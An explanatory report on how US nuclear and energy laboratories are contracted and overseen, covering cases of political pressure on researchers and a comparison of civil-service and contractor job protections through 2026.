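NNSA responded by drastically cutting LANS's fee for fiscal 2014 and withholding a year of contract extension, as Nartker and Jacobson (2015) reported in *Los Alamos Contractor Takes Massive FY 2014 Fee Hit*. It gave LANS zero percent for operations and infrastructure that year, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, although LANS's scores in the other five categories improved. The operations grade was still below "Good" the next year. LANS had not earned the extensions it needed, and NNSA began to prepare another competition.

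It is fair to blame LANS for the drum, since its own staff and subcontractors chose and checked the packing material. But the waste dated from decades of weapons work, and the laboratory was hurrying to meet a removal deadline it had agreed with the state. The laboratory's safety problems also began before LANS took over in 2006, as the university had closed it over safety two years earlier. The evidence shows that a larger fee and commercial partners failed to fix these problems, as they were meant to.

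It is less clear whether science suffered. Charles Shank and Charles Curtis, who helped write a National Academies study of the weapons laboratories, told Congress that morale was falling and the laboratories risked losing their best people. A skeptical column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that they blamed NNSA's micromanagement rather than the companies. NNSA had supervised both the university and its successors, so by their account the change of operator was not the main problem.

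In December 2022, physicists at Livermore's National Ignition Facility became the first to produce a fusion reaction that released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. The university had begun building the facility in the 1990s, and the project had run far behind schedule and over budget. Its success under LLNS owed much to federal funding that continued through five presidencies and two operators.

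### The case for competition, and Triad

Supporters of competition argue that an operator with a permanent contract grows careless. A commission that advised Abraham in 2003 wrote that competition "imposes discipline" in ways that oversight cannot. The university's response to the 2002 scandal gives this some support. Within months it replaced managers and sent in its auditors, and Brooks said that no organization could easily have done more. But it did so before any rival had submitted a bid, so the credible threat of losing the contract may have achieved more than the competition itself.

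The department later wrote, in a passage that Gallo quotes, that most new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones, and that improvements might have come without a competition. A competition takes about 18 months, and each bidder spends an estimated $3 million to $5 million. In December 2009 the department adopted a policy of deciding case by case whether to compete contracts, with a preference for open competition, and Congress stopped adding its yearly requirement to spending laws.

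In June 2018 NNSA chose Triad National Security in the second Los Alamos competition. Triad's members are Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* lists several companies that joined the bid, including the engineering firm Fluor, but they work for Triad and don't own it. The University of California had been part of every Los Alamos operator since 1943, and Gallo reports that critics doubted a team with such a long-standing member would improve safety.

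The available fee was lower under Triad than under LANS. An amendment to Triad's contract lists $40.8 million for the first year, about 2.3% of the estimated cost of the work (NNSA 2025), while LANS could earn an average of about $73 million a year under its original contract. Triad received 81% of the available fee in its first year and 93% in each of the next two. Those payments suggest that NNSA was more satisfied with the work, though NNSA was grading a contractor it had chosen.

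Nonprofit leadership did not fully restore the university's old tax advantages. Local officials had feared that Triad might be exempt from New Mexico's gross receipts tax, which pays for many public services in Los Alamos. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the company had confirmed it would pay.

Triad's owners have less profit at stake than the LANS partners had, so they might find it easier to resist a sponsor. But they still depend on NNSA for their fee and the contract, and the University of California, which lost the laboratory once and then won back a share of it, has good reason to avoid losing it again.

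### Longer contracts for some, new bids for others

Since 2022, NNSA has mostly kept its existing operators. Defense Daily reported that NNSA exercised five one-year options at once that year for the Nevada test site and Los Alamos, as it had for Sandia. Triad's Los Alamos contract now runs to October 2028 and could be worth $25 billion over ten years, according to GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*.

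NNSA went furthest with Sandia, deciding to extend the contract to 2037 without competition. It posted its justification on November 23, 2026, Defense Daily reported. The extension is potentially worth $63.55 billion over ten years, or about $6.4 billion a year. The estimate was $2.6 billion a year when Honeywell won the contract in 2016, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Awards Sandia M&O Contract to Honeywell Subsidiary*. The law normally requires competition for federal contracts but, as Nazzaro explained, makes an exception when an agency needs to keep an essential research capability at an FFRDC.

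There is a reasonable technical case for the longer term. The National Academies warned in 2020 that Sandia's original contract, five years with options for five more, was poorly suited to work that a laboratory has to plan decades ahead. Another change of operator would also risk losing the senior managers again. But NNSA gives up the chance to find out whether another company could run a much larger laboratory better or for less.

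If NNSA uses the full ten years, the contract will still be in force after the presidential inaugurations of 2029, 2033 and 2037. A future energy secretary could end the contract early, as Abraham could have done at Los Alamos, and the weapons work would pass to another operator. The extension makes Honeywell's position safer but doesn't guarantee any scientist's job or program.

The Office of Science's approach has been mixed. On July 14, 2026, the department announced a five-year renewal of the Argonne contract with a company led by the University of Chicago, starting on October 1, according to the university's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC*. The university has run Argonne for eighty years. It kept the contract even though Argonne was one of the five laboratories that Congress singled out in 2003 and a change in the rules was aimed partly at operators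 like the university.

The same office is seeking new bids for the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, which manages fellowships and responds to radiation accidents. Oak Ridge Associated Universities runs the institute under a $1.39 billion contract that ends in September 2027, and the department asked interested organizations to respond by October 7, 2026, ExecutiveGov reported. The institute lost its FFRDC status in 1999, so the department can't use the exception that covers Sandia to justify renewing the contract without competition. The department sometimes competes FFRDC contracts too, and had recently done so for Fermilab and Jefferson Lab.

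### Britain takes back its weapons establishment

Britain tried a different remedy when a contractor disappointed its sponsor. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and builds British nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in southern England. Civil servants ran it until 1993, when the government moved the staff into a company and hired private managers. From 2000 a consortium that included Lockheed Martin held the management contract, which was due to run until 2025.

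In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract early, saying the change would simplify the arrangements and make the ministry more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent. It took full ownership of the company on July 1, 2021. Cost was also a problem. Britain's public auditor had reported in January 2020 that a warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was years late and would cost about £1.8 billion, more than twice the original budget.

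Britain's Ministry of Defence removed AWE's private owners and their profit but kept the company that employed the staff, so workers did not have to become civil servants again. The US Department of Energy could in principle do something similar and avoid paying a new operator's fee each time it competed a laboratory. But it would lose the outside owner that might object to a political order, since the ministry now owns all of AWE's shares and ministers appoint the chair of its board.

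AWE has been through one change of governing party under this arrangement, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. The warhead program continued, but both parties had promised to keep the deterrent. As at Sandia, no government has yet wanted to stop the work.

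## Political pressure on contractor laboratories, 2014–2021

Replacing a laboratory's operator takes years and unsettles thousands of employees, so it is a clumsy way to deal with one unwelcome report. An official who objects to a report can call the laboratory instead, and the operator's managers must then decide how hard to resist.

### The dismissal of James Doyle

James Doyle, a political scientist, had worked at Los Alamos since 1997, mainly on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2013 he worked for LANS, the company that had taken over the laboratory in 2006. That February the London journal Survival published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons," in which he called nuclear deterrence a myth and supported President Obama's goal of a world without nuclear weapons. Doyle had written it in his own time. The laboratory's rules did not require a check for secrets, but he requested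 one, and the classification office cleared the article.

Within a week, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, Scott Gibbs, a senior manager above Doyle, said a scientist on the weapons side of the laboratory had complained that the article might contain classified information. Hours later the laboratory's Washington office told Gibbs that someone on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee had the same concern. The committee's Republican spokesman would neither confirm nor deny this. At the time, Los Alamos managers and Republicans on the committee were seeking money for a $6.5 billion plutonium factory at the laboratory.

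The laboratory's chief classification officer, Daniel Gerth, ruled that the article was classified, although three trained reviewers told him it contained no secrets. Jay Coghlan, who directs Nuclear Watch New Mexico, thought the only possible secret was the article's mention of Israel, whose nuclear weapons the US government does not officially acknowledge.

The laboratory ordered Doyle to bring in his home computer so that security staff could delete his drafts, although nobody asked the journal to withdraw the article. He refused at first. The laboratory suspended his main clearance for a month, canceled his work travel, and later stopped sponsoring his access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. Gibbs called that last step routine. Doyle's lawyer said that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked the access instead of withdrawing its sponsorship.

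Classification officials at the Energy and State Departments agreed with Gerth. On June 24, 2014, the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected Doyle's whistleblower complaint, ruling that a debatable claim that an official had misapplied classification guidance did not reveal a "substantial violation" of the law (*In the matter of James E. Doyle*, 2014). LANS dismissed him on July 8.

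The laboratory attributed the layoff to "unavailable funding" and called it "unrelated to his publications or professional writings," according to POGO's *Concerned Groups Highlight Problems with DOE's Treatment of Political Scientist*. Doyle's former supervisor, Richard Wallace, who respected his work, gave this account some support, telling the Center for Public Integrity that funding for Doyle's kind of expertise had been hard to find for years. An internal review in September 2013 had concluded that the people who thought the article was classified had acted in good faith, though the reviewer criticized the laboratory's unclear rules and poor training.

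Doyle believed that the laboratory had retaliated against him. He said that after an article in 2010 his division leader had told him managers would review articles for "message and political content." Another manager had read a draft of the Survival article and had asked him to add arguments in favor of nuclear weapons. LANS laid off only 14 of its more than 10,000 workers in 2014, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, and POGO wrote that hundreds of other employees short of funding had kept their jobs. Doyle added in a letter to the energy secretary that Gerth had cleared an article by a member of LANS's board that contained the same information (Doyle 2015, in *Doyle Whistleblower Case*).

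LANS dismissed Doyle the day after the Center for Public Integrity asked NNSA about his article. The inquiry probably did not cause the dismissal, because a layoff usually takes longer than a day to arrange. Lack of funding and hostility to his views could both have contributed. Managers who disliked his views might not have tried very hard to find money for him, and a layoff of 14 people gave them a lot of room to choose whom to dismiss.

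In September 2014 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2014) wrote to the Federation of American Scientists that the Department of Energy would not tolerate dismissals over scholarly opinions, and that its inspector general would examine the case. The following February the inspector general issued *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2015), which dealt with classification. Fox News reported that it described at least six documents the laboratory had misclassified. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) wrote that the inquiry into the dismissal itself was still under way, but in August Doyle complained that nobody had carried it out.

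NNSA had meanwhile accepted a second complaint from Doyle, and the two sides had begun mediation, as Jacobson (2015) reported in *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*. In August 2015, LANS asked the department to dismiss that complaint. It is unclear how the case ended.

Doyle lost his job even though he agreed with the president on the subject of his article. Any pressure came from his own laboratory, which earned most of its money from nuclear weapons, and perhaps from Congress. A private employer can protect a scientist from political appointees and still have its own interests that conflict with the scientist's work.

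### The transition team's questions

In December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the presidency, his transition team sent the Energy Department 74 questions. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Trump Transition Raising Anxieties About Future of Climate Research*, the team asked in one question for the names of employees and contractors who had attended United Nations climate conferences, and in another for the names of those who had attended meetings of a government group on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage that carbon dioxide emissions cause.

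Other questions dealt only with the national laboratories. The team asked for each laboratory's top 20 salaried employees and all paid and unpaid outside positions held by staff, Lardner and Daly reported for the Associated Press. It also asked for three years of staff publications, according to Scientific American, and asked about membership in professional societies, according to The Durango Herald. An incoming team could have ordinary reasons to ask what the laboratories cost and produce, but it is harder to see why it needed to know who had attended a climate conference. One department official called the questions a hit list.

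The department refused on December 13. Its spokesman, Eben Burnham-Snyder, said it would hand over all publicly available information but no individual names, according to E&E News' *Agency won’t ID workers who attended climate meetings*. The refusal covered both federal employees and contractors. The department was still under Obama's energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, though it is unclear which official made the decision. A day later, the transition team said that the questionnaire "was not authorized" and that it had counseled the person who sent it, according to International Business Times' *Trump's transition team disowns contentious questionnaire sent to US Energy Department*.

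There is no sign that anyone lost a job over the questionnaire. But the laboratories' operators apparently never had to decide whether to protect their staff, because the department answered for everyone. The department's protection depended on officials who would leave within six weeks. From January 20, 2017, the new president's appointees could ask the operators the same questions directly, and the purchasing rules require a research center to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

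### A study of the power grid

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) in Golden, Colorado, which the government has since renamed, depended heavily on the Energy Department's Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy. NREL's *What Are Federally Funded Research and Development Centers?* describes the office as the lab's "sponsor and primary client." The board of the lab's operator, the Alliance for Sustainable Energy, included one member from each of five universities.

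NREL's Interconnections Seam Study, which cost about $1.6 million, examined whether stronger links between the eastern and western power grids would pay for themselves. The grids have a combined generating capacity of about 950 gigawatts, but little more than one gigawatt can pass between them. The researchers simulated the grid from 2024 to 2038 and found that new long-distance lines would save more than they cost. Wind and solar power could travel farther, and coal plants would close faster. At the request of the study's industry advisers, the main scenario assumed that power plants would pay a rising price for their carbon emissions.

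The project's leader, Aaron Bloom, presented the results in Iowa on July 26, 2018, and his colleague Joshua Novacheck presented them in Kansas on August 14. Career officials at the department had approved both talks. But Catherine Jereza, a political appointee in the Kansas audience, emailed headquarters before Novacheck had finished speaking, according to InvestigateWest's *Who Killed the Supergrid?*, which drew on interviews and more than 900 pages of government records. Eight days later Bloom wrote to industry colleagues that the study had "hit a political trigger point."

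Insiders told InvestigateWest that the acting head of the renewable energy office, Cathy Tripodi, ordered a clampdown, and that her chief of staff, Alex Fitzsimmons, called NREL's director, Martin Keller. NREL then barred Bloom and Novacheck from discussing the study outside the laboratory and removed the results from its website. Keller, Jereza, Tripodi and Fitzsimmons declined to comment.

NREL's managers had an obvious reason to comply. The study accounted for less than 0.25% of the laboratory's $406 million budget that year. Most of that budget came through the renewable energy office, which the administration had repeatedly proposed to cut by more than half. One former department official guessed that Keller had decided to sacrifice one small study to keep the administration happy.

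Drafts from August to November 2018 show how the text changed as it passed between the authors, NREL's managers and the department.

| Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|
| "Carbon policy" scenario | "VG" (variable generation) scenario |
| "Carbon price" | "Emissions price" |
| "Coal plants were retired" | Removed |
| Carbon dioxide emissions fall to 30% of their 2024 level by 2038 | Removed |
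| Charts of coal's shrinking share of power | Removed |

Some of the softening came from the laboratory itself. In November an NREL manager, Douglas Arent, sent Bloom further edits that he hoped would avoid "over reactions" at the department. Bloom left for a private company at the end of the year. A retired adviser to the study said Bloom had expected never to get a decent project at NREL again.

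### The department's reply and the study's release

The department denied that it was suppressing finished work. It said its officials had reviewed preliminary results and decided to add scenarios and improve the modeling of congestion on power lines. James McCalley, an engineering professor at Iowa State University and one of the study's main authors, confirmed that he was doing extra analysis at the department's request. Behr (2019) reported in *Details emerge about DOE ‘super‑grid’ renewable study* that McCalley did not expect the extra work to change the main conclusions, and that the department said the final report might not appear until 2022.

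The extra work on modeling congestion was real, but it does not explain deleting the word "carbon" or stopping two engineers from discussing results they had already presented in public. The department's reply also came after an appointee's complaint and Bloom's email about politics.

In September 2020 the chair of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson, demanded an explanation, and two days later the House passed an energy bill that ordered the study's release. NREL posted a revised version in October, while Trump was still president. One author said the changes had diluted the findings, according to Grist, an environmental magazine that published a second investigation with InvestigateWest.

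A journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers formally published the study in September 2021, under President Biden. Behr (2021) wrote in *DOE study details ‘supergrid’ for high levels of renewables* that NREL now estimated a return of up to $2.50 for each dollar spent on new lines. In July 2018 the trade magazine T&D World had reported returns of between $2.48 and $3.30 for three designs. These figures may not be directly comparable, but the central finding had not changed.

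The change of president got the paper published, but some of the secrecy evidently had other causes. NREL still had no plans to release the full details of its scenarios. Greg Brinkman, a co-author, said they included power companies' confidential data. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that had sued for the records under Trump, was still in court against Biden's Energy Department.

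### Dozens of other reports

The Seam Study was one of many that the department held up. In May 2018 Fitzsimmons had set up a system for political appointees to review reports on sensitive subjects, such as grid reliability or the future of renewable energy, before publication. Grist's article listed at least 46 reports, from the renewable energy office and seven national laboratories, that officials had delayed, downgraded or canceled. Some of these became conference presentations or journal articles, which usually contain less detail.

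Researchers complained that this broke the department's scientific integrity policy, which bars officials from suppressing or altering findings and covers contractors as well as federal employees. The department had never appointed the official who was supposed to enforce the policy. According to several people in the department, one appointee, David Solan, told staff that it did not cover the kind of economic analysis that most often went to political review.

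Civil servants in the renewable energy office and contractor staff at the laboratories were subject to the same review rules, and neither group could publish freely. Private employment gave the laboratories' authors no visible advantage. Bloom left NREL, and Stephen Capanna, who directed the office's strategic analysis as a federal employee, quit in frustration in April 2019.

### Moving the Economic Research Service

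Officials can do far more damage to a federally staffed research body, even without firing anyone over a finding. The Economic Research Service, a part of the Agriculture Department staffed by federal employees, studies food, farming and rural America. In August 2018 the department announced that it would move the service and an agency that awards research grants out of Washington. It chose the Kansas City region on June 13, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and moved most of the positions that October.

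The department said the move would bring the agencies closer to farmers and save more than $300 million over 15 years. But its analysis left out the cost of losing staff, Government Executive (2023) reported, citing GAO. Mick Mulvaney, Trump's acting chief of staff, joked that the move was "a wonderful way to streamline government," according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*. His remark suggests that at least one senior official welcomed the departures, but it does not prove that the department wanted to silence particular economists.

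More than half the staff of each agency left, and FEDweek cited a Congressional Research Service estimate of about two thirds. The Economic Research Service produced fewer key reports in fiscal 2019 and 2020, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022). Agri-Pulse reported that within about two years the agencies had largely recovered in size and output, but most of their employees were new.

Civil service protection did not stop the Agriculture Department from moving these jobs about a thousand miles away, which forced the economists to relocate or leave. An energy secretary would find it much harder to move Los Alamos, with its plutonium facilities, or NREL, with its test equipment. That difference has more to do with facilities and equipment than with who employs the staff. A contractor's office of analysts would be easier to move, although the sponsor would have to do it through the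 contract.

### Pressure that leaves no record

The number of known cases does not reliably show how often officials pressured laboratories. The Doyle dispute became public because he fought it and spoke to reporters. Somebody gave the transition team's questions to the press, and InvestigateWest reconstructed the Seam Study's history from leaked drafts and public records requests. Without those documents, few people outside NREL and the department would have known how the study's text had changed.

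NREL's behavior shows that an operator with university members on its board does not always defend its researchers' work. But it can't show that operators rarely do, because successful resistance also often goes unreported. A laboratory director who talked an official out of an order would have little reason to publicize it and embarrass the sponsor.

Researchers may also change their work before any official asks. Michael Webber, an energy researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, led a separate grid study for the department, whose leaders disliked the study's conclusions. He said nobody had ever told him what to find, but he "could sort of read the winds." An NREL researcher told InvestigateWest that the laboratory's own managers discussed anything controversial, and most likely removed it, before a report went to Washington. NREL denied that its internal review had delayed or canceled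 any reports.

Civil servants in the renewable energy office described a similar silence at headquarters. Reports sent for review got no answer. One civil servant said this was because the appointees "don't want to get caught saying no." Without a refusal, reporters had no decision to uncover, and the appointees could always say that the review was continuing.

The figure of 46 reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports the department released on time. Three senior laboratory researchers said they knew of at least 25 laboratory reports delayed for more than six months under Trump, and only a handful in the 16 years of Bush and Obama. They were well placed to notice, but they were comparing recent events with memories up to two decades old, and they had reason to be angry. Submission and release dates for laboratory reports under several presidents would be better evidence,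 though even a complete set would miss any studies that researchers decided not to propose.

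## Civil service protection and contractor employment compared, 2020–2026

A scientist who insists on publishing an unwelcome finding may risk losing their job. That risk depends partly on the employer, because Congress has given career federal scientists job rights that contractors' scientists lack. Since 2025 the Trump administration has weakened those rights, which narrows the gap between the two groups without making contractors' scientists safer.

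### How an agency can dismiss a career scientist

A new federal scientist usually serves one or two years on probation, when dismissal is easiest. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to let probationary employees go unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. FEDweek explained that agencies have sole discretion in weighing the employee's conduct and the agency's needs. Since September 2, 2026, only four groups of dismissed probationary employees can appeal, according to *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals*, a guide by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel rules.

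After an employee's probation ends, the agency needs a reason to fire them. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) describes two procedures, named after chapters of the civil service law. Chapter 43 covers poor performance and requires the agency to first give the employee a chance to improve. Chapter 75 covers misconduct and other grounds. Under either, the employee normally gets 30 days' notice, can answer the charges, and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) and then to a federal court.

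Under Chapter 75, the agency has to prove its case, so a scientist who has done nothing wrong only needs to show that the stated reason fails, not that officials disliked her research. But Chapter 75 does not cover a transfer at the same grade and pay, such as the Economic Research Service's move to Kansas City.

In July 2026 OPM and the MSPB proposed two changes that would make it easier to remove employees for cause. MeriTalk's *OPM Wants to Simplify Firing Federal Workers* reported that one would set a default limit of 30 days on the time an employee gets to improve, and the other would loosen the test for judging whether a penalty is too harsh. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that the existing process was too complicated and let poor performers hold back their teams.

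The other change took effect on July 30. OPM can now direct an agency to remove a current employee as unsuitable for public service, on grounds that include filing taxes late and refusing to honor a nondisclosure agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's New Rule Expands Grounds To Fire Federal Workers*. OPM says it will weigh how serious each case is. Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* that the rule blocks most avenues of appeal.

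### Layoffs of federal staff

Chapters 43 and 75 do not apply when an agency eliminates posts for lack of money or work. Congress requires agencies to consider tenure, performance, veterans' preference and length of service when they lay off employees. Tenure and length of service used to count most, but recent performance ratings come first for notices issued since September 2, 2026, as Kupor (2026) explained in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*. Employees still get at least 60 days' notice in most cases and can inspect the list that ranks them against colleagues.

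Federal employees now appeal layoffs to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) instead of the Merit Systems Protection Board. OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026) says the new process will be faster and more consistent. The change also means that OPM, which is under the president and wrote the layoff rules, will decide whether other agencies under the president followed them.

An agency can avoid ranking people altogether if it abolishes every position in a unit within 180 days. In comments that Democracy Forward, a legal group suing the administration, put on its website, opponents of the new rules wrote that objective procedures "distinguish a lawful RIF from a purge." (RIF, for "reduction in force," is the government's term for a layoff.)

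Courts have sometimes protected federal employees from layoffs. During the 2025 government shutdown, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies received layoff notices. A federal judge in California blocked the layoffs, and the agencies reinstated those already laid off. In September 2026 the administration agreed to withdraw its blanket permission for layoffs during shutdowns, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. Unions brought the case on behalf of thousands of people, and a single scientist could not easily have brought it alone.

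### What protects a contractor's scientist

Most scientists at contractor-run laboratories work at will, as is normal for private jobs in nearly every state. Their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, or for no reason. Discrimination law still applies, and an operator that promises job security may have to pay for breaking the promise, as Livermore's operator did after the 2008 layoffs.

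Some employers offer more job protection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's staff work for the University of California, whose personnel policies give many career employees notice of dismissal, a stated reason and a way to file a grievance. A union contract can require just cause for dismissal, though most laboratory scientists aren't covered by one. These policies and contracts bind the employer, but they can't require the government to keep funding a project.

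The Constitution gives contractor employees little extra protection. The First Amendment restrains the government and public universities, but not a company such as Honeywell. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce a private body into punishing speech for them. That ruling might help a scientist who wrote an article in his own time. It would probably be less help to one who wrote a laboratory report, because the court held in 2006 that even public employees have no First Amendment protection for what they write as part of their jobs.

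Scientists who work for contractors rely mainly on whistleblower law for protection. In 2013, Congress passed Section 4712 of the federal contracting code, which covers employees of contractors to civilian agencies. A similar law covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors.

| | Career federal scientist | Contractor's scientist under section 4712 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects covered | Lawbreaking, gross waste or mismanagement, abuse of authority, danger to the public | Much the same, but mostly tied to a federal contract or grant |
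| Does the law name censorship of research? | Yes, since 2012, if it would lead to one of those harms | No |
| Can the scientist go to the press? | Yes, unless the information is classified or secret by statute | No, only to listed recipients such as Congress or an inspector general |
| Who investigates | Office of Special Counsel | The agency's inspector general |
| Who decides first | MSPB | The head of the agency |
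| Jury trial | No | Yes, if the agency head refuses relief or takes too long |

Scientists who work for contractors have narrower protection than federal scientists, but they can take their cases to a more independent forum. A jury can order the contractor to pay even if the energy secretary has already sided with the contractor. Federal scientists' cases go to bodies whose leaders the president has replaced. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board.

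As enacted, Section 4712 forbids an operator from punishing a whistleblower even when a federal official asks it to, unless the official has the authority to give a binding order and does so. A formal order may therefore protect the operator better than an informal request would.

The Energy Department has a separate complaint program for its contractors' employees, through which it can order an operator to reinstate someone. The department's own hearings office decides these cases, and James Doyle lost his first complaint against Los Alamos there.

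None of these laws protects a scientific result as such. A researcher who finds that a reactor design is uneconomic, for example, has not reported wrongdoing. A federal scientist in that position can still rely on Chapters 43 and 75, while a contractor's scientist has to fit the dispute into a whistleblower claim or show some other illegal motive.

### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

In October 2020, two weeks before the presidential election, Donald Trump issued an executive order creating Schedule F, a new category for career employees in posts that influence policy. Employees moved into it would have lost the usual protection against dismissal. Joe Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before any agency had carried it out. In April 2024 his administration issued a rule that let employees appeal if an agency moved them into such a category against their will.

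Trump restored the order on January 20, 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career. OPM proposed regulations that April, and about 94% of the public comments opposed them, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). OPM published the final rule on February 6, 2026, and it took effect on March 9. The rule removed the right of appeal established under Biden.

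Trump's order relies on an exception in civil service law. Chapter 75 does not cover posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character," and the law lets OPM exclude them from Chapter 43 as well. Earlier presidents applied that wording mainly to political appointees, but Trump's order applies it to career staff who would normally stay when a president leaves. The president, rather than OPM, decides which posts to move, and the administration argues that this puts the choice outside the law under which courts review agency decisions.

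On June 3, 2026, Trump moved just under 8,000 posts into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM had estimated. About 97% of the posts moved were at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, or higher, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. An official said there were no plans to add more, but WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reported that the administration had not ruled it out.

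An agency can now dismiss Schedule Policy/Career employees without notice, a chance to improve or an appeal to the MSPB. They can still take disclosures to the Office of Special Counsel, but Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reports that they must take retaliation complaints to their own agency's lawyers. OPM has told managers to base dismissals on performance, conduct or the needs of the job. The executive order also bars decisions based on party affiliation, but the agency that dismisses an employee is the one that enforces these limits.

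Few working scientists appear to be among the 8,000. The moved posts include heads of regional offices, program managers, officials who oversee grants, and several chief information officers. FedScoop's *Nearly 8,000 federal positions lose workforce protections under Trump order* reports that some of the jobs involve artificial intelligence. The American Educational Research Association (2026) warned that the category could extend to staff at federal research and statistical agencies.

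The change may still affect scientists at contractor-run laboratories through the officials who fund their work. A career program manager who works at will takes a bigger risk in defending an unpopular project to a new appointee than one who is hard to dismiss, and the contractor's scientists cannot restore the manager's job protection.

### The lawsuits, as of December 2026

The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump restored the order, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and several unions brought another case in Maryland. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that Congress allows exceptions to civil service protection only where necessary. Both cases were apparently still undecided in December 2026.

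A separate set of cases could matter more. The administration has dismissed hundreds of federal employees by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, instead of following civil service procedures. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that argument in the case of two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch. Their lawyer says the reasoning would let a president fire every civil servant at will.

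In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department has since quoted the opinion's broad references to the president's "subordinates" to defend other dismissals, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. But the court said it was not ruling on other officials, and Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that civil service laws ordinarily give rank-and-file staff considerable protection.

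Trial judges have been skeptical of the Article II argument. In October Judge Jesse Furman of New York wrote that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). Another judge let a former immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, 2026). The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews MSPB decisions, agreed to hear the Jackler case, and legal scholars expect it to reach the Supreme Court. If the administration wins there, federal scientists could lose their main advantage over scientists employed by contractors.

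### Two scientists with the same finding

In a hypothetical case under the rules described above, Ruiz works for the Energy Department at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and Cole works for Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Both have finished probation, and neither is in Schedule Policy/Career. In late 2026 they find that gas wells leak twice as much methane as the government has estimated, and a political appointee objects.

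Ruiz has no statutory right to publish, so the appointee can have her managers delay her paper or move her to other work. To dismiss her, the department must bring a charge and prove it. The law may protect her if she tells a reporter that officials hid a danger to public health. A dispute over her dismissal or over that disclosure could end up before the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB).

The appointee cannot give orders to Cole's manager in the same way and has to go through Battelle. If Battelle refuses, the appointee would need the energy secretary to demand Cole's removal under the contract. If Battelle agrees, it can dismiss her without giving a reason. She could sue only if she had reported wrongdoing to someone on section 4712's list, which does not include the reporter, or if Battelle had broken another law or a promise.

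Cole's safety at this stage depends on Battelle's willingness to say no, while Ruiz's depends on a legal process. Ruiz is better off than Cole if Battelle gives in, but Cole may be better off if Battelle refuses, because the dispute might never reach her.

Congress then accepts a smaller budget for methane research. Ruiz's laboratory must lay off either her or one colleague, a veteran without a serious disability. Under the rules of September 2026, each of an employee's three latest ratings earns seven points for a level 5, five for a level 4 and three for a level 3. The colleague gets three extra points for military service.

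| Employee | Last three ratings | Rating points | Veterans' points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, if her latest rating is level 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Ruiz, if her latest rating is level 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Her colleague | 4, 4, 3 | 13 | 3 | 16 |

One slightly lower rating after the dispute would put Ruiz below her colleague. A manager would have a ready excuse, because OPM has capped high ratings at 40%, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026). FEDmanager's *OPM Releases New Guidance* reported that OPM says it has safeguards against using ratings to target individuals in a layoff. Ruiz would get notice, see the ranking, and might have a right to take a post held by someone ranked lower. She could then appeal to OPM.

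Battelle can choose whom to lay off by its own criteria, subject to any plan the department has to approve. Cole might get severance pay, and a federal law on mass layoffs would require 60 days' notice if enough people lost their jobs at once. She has no general right to see how she ranked or to appeal to an outside body. In practice, her best protection is that Battelle could move her to a project for another customer. Neither scientist can make anyone restore the methane program.

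**A change in dismissal rules.** The president extends Schedule Policy/Career to senior researchers, including Ruiz. She loses the protections of Chapters 43 and 75 and cannot appeal her reclassification to the MSPB. She could join a lawsuit arguing that the president has interpreted "policy-making" too broadly.

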